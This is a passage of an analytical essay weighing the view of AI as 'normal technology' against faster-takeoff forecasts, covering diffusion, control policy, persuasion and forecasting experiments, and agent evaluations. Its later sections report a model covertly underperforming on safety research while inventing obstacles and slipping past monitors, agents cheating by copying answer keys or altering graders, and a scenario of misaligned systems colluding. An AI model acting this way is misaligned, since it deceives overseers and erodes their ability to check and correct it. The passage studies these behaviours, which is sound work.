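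Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan thinks adaptation has hardly begun even in software engineering, where programmers adopted AI early. He speculates that cheap, reliable coding agents might lead businesses to write their own software for each team, which would leave software vendors with less to do. This would change contracts, careers and whole departments as well as code.

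Suppose a change needs two years of research, three of product development, five of early adoption and twenty of adaptation. Instant research would cut the total from 30 years to 28. If AI also halved each later stage, the total would fall to 14. Whether AI can speed up the later stages therefore matters much more than how quickly the models improve.

For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. When their essay attracted new interest in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, they objected that neither one weak release nor a sudden breakthrough should decide whether people agree with them. On this reasoning, even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not change their forecast.

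### What happened in electrified factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which shows that a technology can work well for decades before it brings much benefit. Much of this history comes from the economic historian Paul David. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* summarises David's finding that factory owners took decades to put a small motor on each machine, although the step seems obvious in hindsight.

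At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same shafts, the same machines, and the same jobs in the same order. This produced almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to Buteau in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. This arrangement led towards the assembly line. Workers needed different training, employers changed how they hired and fired, and governments passed new labour laws. Narayanan says the whole process took 40 years.

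The delay was partly due to ignorance, but David argued that many owners also had serviceable steam-powered plants and would have lost money by scrapping them early. The new design made most sense for a new factory, so how fast it spread depended partly on how fast old factories wore out.

A firm can make the same mistake as the early factory owners. If an AI system reads a contract in a minute but the contract then waits a week for a committee, the firm has saved little. To gain more, the firm has to decide whether it needs the committee, who will answer for errors, and what the people who used to read contracts should do.

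But the comparison with electric motors has limits. Unlike a motor, AI might help managers find and test new ways of working. A new firm can also organise itself around AI from the start, often without constructing a building. The AI Futures Project argues that AI fits into existing work unusually easily, because a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. Easy adoption would bring the first, modest gains quickly, but it would not by itself bring the larger gains that come from redesigning work.

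Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, find that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", which, like the compound microscope, makes research more efficient. They expect generative AI to raise productivity but warn that economies have taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. Electrification, which took 40 years, supports that warning, but one case is not enough to predict how long AI will take.

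### Capability and power

The argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A model might be able to run a power station but have no access to one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, and they want people to control how capability turns into power.

Like Grace, who compares a Stone Age genius with a modern American, they attribute human power mainly to tools, knowledge and institutions. They therefore regard AI as adding to human ability, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it.

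To keep control of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when something unusual happens. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because the approver would soon stop checking carefully, or a less careful competitor would win the business. In the 2025 guide, they write that control without alignment does not even seem particularly hard.

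The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this claim. The agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, which shows that skill at hacking can lead directly to some power. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have stopped the attack, and perhaps it would have. But that answer will become weaker if attackers' abilities outgrow the defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the gap will become very large, partly because they object to treating intelligence as a single scale. The AI Futures Project also replies that Mozart was plainly smarter than a tree shrew, even if nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein, so a comparison can be clear in extreme cases even when it is vague in close ones.

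Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that they think few important tasks resemble chess. Narayanan's slides distinguish three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a fast machine can far outperform people. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task, and in medical research it is missing knowledge, which someone has to gather from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about two important tasks, forecasting and persuasion.

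The AI Futures Project sees no reason for ability to top out at the level of today's best humans. In many fields, people have hailed one genius as the limit of human ability, and then another has done better. Treating the current record as final would be like seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never meant human ability has a fixed biological limit. They define human ability to include tools, so better AI also raises the performance of people who use it. But under this definition, a team's performance can count as human ability even when the human contributes little to it. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but today a human partner adds almost nothing to the best programs. It matters for control whether the people in such a team can still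 understand and overrule the machine.

### Work as the direction of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be directing AI, which includes specifying tasks, checking results and deciding what a system may do. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which redefined work almost completely as machines took over much manual labour.

Narayanan uses radiology as a warning against assuming that AI will replace whole jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but the profession is now forecast to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of separate tasks, and does not attribute the expected growth to any particular skill in which radiologists outperform AI.

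In his July 2026 keynote, he described a future of human and AI "co-superintelligence" and advised his audience to build skills that complement AI. He warned that if AI turns out to amplify human work, people who rush to get rich before their skills lose value may waste their best years for learning.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a difficulty for this argument. It interprets Narayanan as describing a world in which chief executives leave most large decisions to AI, and argues that a machine capable of this would be close to human in general intelligence. When machines replaced muscle, people moved into work that used their brains. The post asks what work would be left for people if machines took over that too.

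Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will direct and control AI, but their own criticism of rubber-stamp approval applies here. An executive who always accepts recommendations they cannot judge has only formal authority. For the prediction to hold, people would need enough independent knowledge to notice bad advice and enough time to intervene. A company reorganised around the speed of its AI might not give them that knowledge or time.

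### Services without a single agent

One commenter on that post suggested that executives might rely on many narrow systems, none of them close to a general mind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had already developed this idea in detail, under the name "comprehensive AI services", in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

A service in Drexler's sense does a particular kind of task for a client, such as translating a document or designing an engine, within limits on time and resources. The services are comprehensive because they include developing new services. Suppose a city wants a new bridge. Several systems propose designs, others estimate costs and look for weaknesses, and officials choose among the results. More systems then help with construction and check the work. The arrangement could far outperform human engineers, although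 none of the systems has a lasting goal about the city or the world.

Drexler also described how AI technology could improve recursively without any system improving itself. Researchers automate the steps of AI development one at a time. One service prepares data, another proposes a training method, a third runs tests, and the improved products go back into the development process. In the usual account of recursive self-improvement, an AI rewrites itself and becomes a more capable version of the same agent.

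This separation would help people keep control. A developer could compare designs from systems with different training and reward other systems for finding faults in those designs. Several independent systems would have to collude for a dangerous plan to pass this review, and the developer could make collusion harder by limiting what the systems know and how they communicate.

Unlike Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, Drexler's services are allowed to act in the world as long as their tasks are bounded. The bounds are the proposal's weak point, because a client could build an agent by connecting a planning service to others that write code and spend money, and giving the combination a broad aim. A client could also build an agent from Bengio's predictor. Clients might also prefer a single system that remembers the whole project to separate services that have to pass information back and forth.

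AI development since 2019 has been mixed evidence for Drexler's model. He emphasised specialised systems, whereas companies have trained large models that can do many kinds of work. But people usually use those models for separate tasks with a definite end, and often have one model check another, much as he imagined. He acknowledged that someone might still build the kind of unified agent Bostrom feared, but he expected that people would already have very powerful AI services that could help contain it.

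### Models as cultural technology

A third version of the argument is based on the information that large models contain. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans describe these models as a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and argue that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents.

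Earlier examples include writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses the scattered knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number. A government office turns complicated lives into categories that officials can act on. A large model condenses an enormous body of text and images into a form that people can query in ordinary language. Each of these methods loses detail but lets a society coordinate on a scale that conversation alone could not support.

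This account directs attention to who produced the information, who profits from it, and whether the condensed version makes culture more uniform. It fits a model that has learned mostly by imitating human writing, but fits less well when a model also learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. For example, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on existing mathematics, but the proof itself was new.

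The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is also less reassuring about control than it may seem. People create and maintain both, but a market can crash when no one in it wants it to, and a bureaucracy can keep following a rule that none of its officials would defend. So even if AI is a social technology, people may not be able to direct it.

Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Farrell's group all reject the idea that advanced AI will be a single mind facing humanity, but they disagree about much else. Drexler accepts that AI could become superintelligent and improve quickly once it automates research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of superintelligence is mistaken, as is the expectation of a rapid transformation. Farrell's group thinks the model's intelligence is the wrong subject to focus on, and offers no comparable timetable.

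They also differ on where control comes from. Drexler relies on system design, so his model would fail if long-lived, unified agents proved much more useful than bounded services. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on organisations, laws and security, which could fail even if every system were a bounded service. Farrell's group treats control as something people contest, as they did over the press and the market. Drexler's position shows that the technology view doesn't require AI to be modest or slow, and on that point he is closer to the AI Futures Project than to Narayanan and Kapoor.

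### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy proposal is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. Their case for resilience has little to do with the slow pace of economic change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for a large organisation to reorganise. The outcome then depends on whether new capabilities help attackers or defenders more, and on how well people have prepared.

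Cybersecurity is the argument's best example. Automated programs have searched for software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so the programs became an important part of defence. The transition was still rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take major websites offline.

Someone planning a biological attack with good advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

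Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction would work worse for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. A bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep capabilities scarce, a government might have to license new models, ban the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and perhaps limit where researchers can work. If the restriction failed, a society that had neglected its defences would face the new capabilities all at once.

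Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions. They regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, and they think well-designed tests before release could give defenders extra time. They also concede that resilience requires a lot from government, including new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the United States is not good at this. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. A fair assessment would therefore compare imperfect restrictions with the resilience that governments are likely to achieve, which may fall well short of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

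The larger objection is that resilience could fail if their prediction about AI is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged the dilemma in their original essay, where they wrote that policies suited to one future could make the other more dangerous:

| | AI remains a technology that people direct | AI becomes an agent that people cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| **Resilience with wide access to AI** | Many defenders have good tools, and one failure does limited damage | More developers can release a system that nobody can contain |
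| **Restriction on who may build AI** | Power gathers in a few companies and governments | Developers gain time to solve alignment, if the restriction holds |

The AI Futures Project argues that a defence built on AI is worthless if the defenders' systems are as misaligned as the attackers'. In one of its scenarios, the United States and China deploy misaligned systems against each other, and the systems make a deal between themselves. The group also doubts that wide access to AI makes it easier for governments to respond. It asks whether a state could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly if there were a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies.

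A calculation shows why the two sides find it hard to compromise. Suppose uncontrollable AI would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary restriction. A restriction certain to prevent this disaster would be worth imposing if the chance of disaster exceeded about 0.1%. If the restriction had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, the threshold would rise to about 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such calculations. They argue that nobody has similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate the chance of disaster, and that published guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project answers that estimates of the annual risk of death from nuclear war have also differed tenfold, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take nuclear war seriously. It compares them to people who thought a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for in early 2020, when the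 virus was already spreading quickly in Wuhan. The comparison is a fair reason not to treat an unknown risk as zero, but it does not show that a restriction would work, and in the calculation above the chance of success mattered as much as the chance of disaster.

In practice, the two camps are closer than the table suggests. Both support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The AI Futures Project denies that it wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects large companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, and would concentrate on those companies and on treaties between states.

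In a 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm largely endorses the technology view but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience and do too little about the concentration of power in a few technology companies. They share this worry, and it is one of their reasons for opposing nonproliferation. However, wide access to models would not necessarily spread the profits or political influence that come with the models.

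Their essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap, because armed forces now buy advanced AI from civilian companies. The framework draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how technology spreads among rival powers, but it can't be used to determine whether a state's lead in military AI would let it dominate others.

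### The exception for self-improvement

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument that AI's effects would be slow would apply even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. They repeated the point in the guide that September. They reasoned that improving its own design does not give a system permission to run drug trials or the ability to reform a legal system. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

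In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan moved this exception from a footnote into the main claim, introducing it with the words "unless and until", though he said he was not very worried about self-improvement.

By making an exception for self-improvement, Narayanan concedes that a large enough increase in capability might also weaken the limits outside AI systems, perhaps by helping people to redesign organisations or by making some organisations unnecessary. If those limits were certain to hold, faster research would not matter and the framework would need no exception. His forecast therefore depends on how likely self-improvement is. The AI Futures Project expected it within two to ten years when it replied to the original essay, so part of the disagreement about slow diffusion is a disagreement about AI research.

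The word "discontinuity" is also a problem because the AI Futures Project expects very fast growth without one. The group compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the earlier example with a return to research of 2, software efficiency grew sixteenfold in about 31 months without a break in the curve. Someone waiting for a discontinuity could see this growth and conclude that the framework still applied. A better condition would compare the speed of AI progress with how fast firms and governments can respond.

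Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make the question more measurable. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. In August 2026, they published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents early evidence from two case studies. A finding of this kind can go out of date within months. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled an interview in which Narayanan said he would substantially revise his views if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test is more concrete than a discontinuity, though people could still argue about how general and reliable the assistant would have to be.

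Ohm thinks the word "normal" is useful mainly because it puts the burden of proof on people who predict something unprecedented. This is a reasonable starting point for forecasts about jobs, because employers and governments can revise their plans as the statistics change. It is less suitable for the danger of losing control of AI, because decisive evidence might arrive too late to use.

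## What controlled tests show about ability and goal-directed behaviour

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". Recent experiments bear on both predictions.

This wording makes the predictions hard to refute. The trained humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools, and "meaningfully" has no numerical threshold. The prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interest, so an AI could be better than everyone at changing opinions without refuting the prediction.

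### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election and no available information could improve on that estimate. The best possible forecast, 70%, would score 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60% would score 0.22. In both cases, 0.21 of the score comes from chance, which Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error. They think skilled human forecasters have little other error left to remove.

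The AI Futures Project uses the history of forecasting to argue that the limit may be further off. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and methods for combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy further.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which compares models with people on questions about future events. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101, where lower is better. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better therefore held at that point, although many of the questions concerned prices, weather and other statistics instead of geopolitics. The institute's straight-line projection was that models would match superforecasters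 around the end of 2026, which would still be consistent with the prediction. The results predate several generations of models, so they are weak evidence of how today's models compare with superforecasters.

Researchers can sometimes measure irreducible error directly by repeating the event being forecast, though they cannot do this for one-off events such as elections. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each to see how much the scores varied by chance. On their scale, a forecaster who expects the last score to recur has an error of 0.608, and chance alone accounts for at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and would close 90% of it by late 2030 if the trend continued. Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask people to make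 the same predictions, so the test does not show how close humans are to the limit.

### Persuasion

AI now changes opinions more effectively than trained people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

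The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
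| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their own past conversations. The debaters' results did not improve significantly.

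When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds each time, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across people and AI systems, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

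This makes persuasion look more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The debaters had reached the limit of how fast a person can recall and type facts, but not the limit of what could change someone's mind. To defend their prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on the tools it allows people to use. The debaters used the coaching tool only to prepare, and a team that could paste from a well-organised bank of facts during the conversation might do better.

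### Whether a donation is against the donor's interest

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

If self-interest means money, the donors acted against it and the prediction failed in this setting. But people care about more than money, and a donor who wants to help children has a good reason to give after learning that a small gift achieves more than expected. The researchers had told the AI to provide concrete facts about what donations accomplish, and donors lost at most part of a small bonus.

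In a stronger test, researchers would use something people would reject on reflection, such as a bad insurance policy, and ask them about it later. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another chance to donate after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision. The conversation apparently created no lasting commitment, but this does not show whether anyone regretted the first gift.

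Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to testing harm. They had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and found that it could raise belief as well as lower it. But promoting a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, and the experiments included no human persuaders. Telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to mislead.

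Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Getting people to act against their own interest will often require manipulation, but the donation experiment tested persuasion. It therefore doesn't settle the prediction on its most natural reading. The broader argument for the prediction, that skilled humans are already near the limit, looks much weaker.

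An AI that succeeds in an experiment may still have little influence elsewhere. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Besides being open, the single conversation focused on the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention it. The experiment suggests that people's attention is a major limit on AI persuasion.

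In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI's persuasive skill has had the effects outside studies that its scores would suggest. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. However, a campaign using a political chatbot has trouble reaching voters, while the people who supervise an AI agent at work already read what it writes. The difficulty of reaching an audience therefore offers no protection against a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues mention, that a system with bad aims could persuade its own auditors.

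### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long the professionals take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

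The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an April estimate of 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

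The tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, so a two-hour task would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that in METR's earlier tasks a computer scored every answer, nobody had to deal with other agents, and mistakes rarely had lasting consequences.

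OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites estimates that an expert in a particular project can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses. The experts' familiarity with their own projects could therefore explain most of the difference between the two time horizons.

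The difference is larger if agents must succeed 80% of the time. Naam calculates that they can then manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that, by this standard, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

The missing quality is reliability, which the Princeton group had studied separately. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, published in February 2026 by Stephan Rabanser with Narayanan and Kapoor, evaluates whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. A notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says the proposal measures reliability separately from accuracy. The study found that recent gains in ability had brought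 only small gains in reliability.

A single success rate doesn't show how predictably an agent fails. Two agents that each complete 80% of their jobs would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, even if one always fails at the same kind of job and the other fails at random. The first would save much more labour, because its owner can give that kind of job to someone else, while the second agent's owner has to check everything.

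### Research judgement

Automating AI research would also require judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to test this ability separately from coding. Either the model being tested or a human expert plans each experiment, and the same coding agent carries it out. Each run can use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

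One study recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final result has grown much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result. The experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

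Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions contained none either. The tasks may have rewarded good combinations of known methods, so this result does not show that people are more inventive than models.

TasteVal gives the researcher a quick and accurate score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison with experts was also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the score available. The drop is still consistent with results from tests that provide no such score.

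*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asks a model to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the model barely beat chance. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, whereas TasteVal measures what happened when someone ran the experiment. Experts can be wrong about a proposal, but for many proposals nobody will have a better answer than theirs for months or years.

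METR's November report included hard-to-score tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

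The Princeton group's two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* support the same conclusion. Case studies let researchers follow an agent through a long project and see where it goes wrong, which they can't learn from a success rate, but two are too few to establish how often agents fail.

These results are consistent with one another if the main advantage of current models is rapid search guided by feedback. The models do very well when a test, a score or a proof checker measures their progress, and less well when they have to decide what counts as progress. Reinforcement learning would produce this pattern, because it works best where a computer can check success. The pattern matters for recursive self-improvement because AI could greatly speed up the search involved in research while people still chose the problems. It is unclear how long people would keep that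 role. A company could train models to choose problems by using its researchers' past choices as data, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training directly for this skill.

### Claude's lead in the Riemann proof

The division of work between human and model can shift during a single project, as it did in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge supplied the early direction, and Claude had taken the lead by the end. Human guidance mattered most when nobody could yet check whether the approach was promising. The model needed much less help once the work was to establish definite steps.

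This was safe because Alpöge could rely on the proof checker Lean instead of understanding every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, which gives mathematicians a better chance of learning why it works.

Few other fields have anything like Lean. If an AI outpaced its supervisor while designing a drug or a military plan, the supervisor would have to trust the AI, slow it down or wait for results. The Riemann case therefore shows that people can direct work they don't fully understand, as long as they can state exactly what they want and check whether they got it.

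It was also one project, not an experiment, so nobody knows whether Claude would have found the same route without Alpöge's hint, or how many other mathematicians could have given it. To find out, researchers could give a model several open problems with and without an expert's suggestions.

### Worse work on safety research

Doing a task well is weak evidence that a system has goals of its own. To test for such goals, researchers have to look at cases where the system departs from its instructions. A departure may come from a stable goal, a habit learned in training, or an effect of the test itself. A stable goal should appear in many settings, and a system that has one should look for another route when someone blocks the first. A habit learned in training should appear in situations that resemble the training and weaken when developers change what they reward. An effect of the test should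 disappear when researchers reword the instructions or make the setting more realistic.

OpenAI staff had seen the model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports the company's follow-up test, which gave the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work to improve AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

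A lack of skill cannot easily explain the difference, because the tasks were matched. The difference is also unlikely to be only an effect of the test, since staff had noticed the behaviour in their own work before the experiment. It grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training produced or strengthened it, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitors and similar work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. So the model may have objected to particular work, as an employee might. But an employee who pretends the job can't be done is harder to manage than one who refuses, because the employer doesn't learn about the disagreement.

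This result is evidence for one part of the superior-agent view. Training can produce a preference that the developer did not intend, and a model can act on it without saying so. The result is not evidence for a stable goal, and nothing in it suggests that GPT-6 Astra sought resources or control. A further experiment could test for a stable goal by assuring the model that it may refuse, describing the same work differently and giving it fewer chances to stall. If the model then refused openly, the concealment would look like a habit, but if it found new ways to hold back across all these versions, the case for a persistent aim would be much stronger.

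The result is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on monitoring to keep systems under control, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Deliberately mediocre research is harder to detect than a break-in, which can leave an obvious trace, because it looks much like an honest failure. When a model scores badly on safety research, as some did on TASTE, we also can't tell from the score alone whether it lacked judgement or held back, although nobody has shown that holding back explains the TASTE results.

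### Cheating on tasks

Agents sometimes get a high score by breaking the rules, for example by copying an answer key or changing the program that grades them. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

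Cheating of this kind probably begins as a habit. If a developer's tests have loopholes, reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of exploiting them. The cheating usually ends with the task, because its only use is to get the score. Cheating to gain something the agent could use on later tasks would be better evidence of a lasting goal.

The differences between models also suggest that cheating isn't an inevitable result of greater ability. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the most capable, yet they cheated far less than the models at the bottom of the ranking, one of which also came from Google. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal, which supports the technology view. Stronger models may instead be better at noticing when they are being tested, and the rates alone can't separate these explanations.

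The design of a test also affects how often models cheat. Jaffe and Sherburn audited their runs and found no cheating in the official submissions of the current leading models. They credit this partly to careful instructions and to an environment with few loopholes. Gray Swan's results do not conflict with theirs, because its scenarios were different and a model's cheating rate describes how it behaves under a particular temptation.

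A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model is trustworthy in general. An agent could follow every rule of a task and still deliberately do poor work, as GPT-6 Astra did. Gray Swan tested a later version, so the low score in its test may reflect OpenAI's improvements, or the two tests may have measured different things.

### Limits of controlled tests

Tests can rule out frequent misbehaviour much more easily than rare misbehaviour. If an agent behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs, on tasks like those the agent will face in use.

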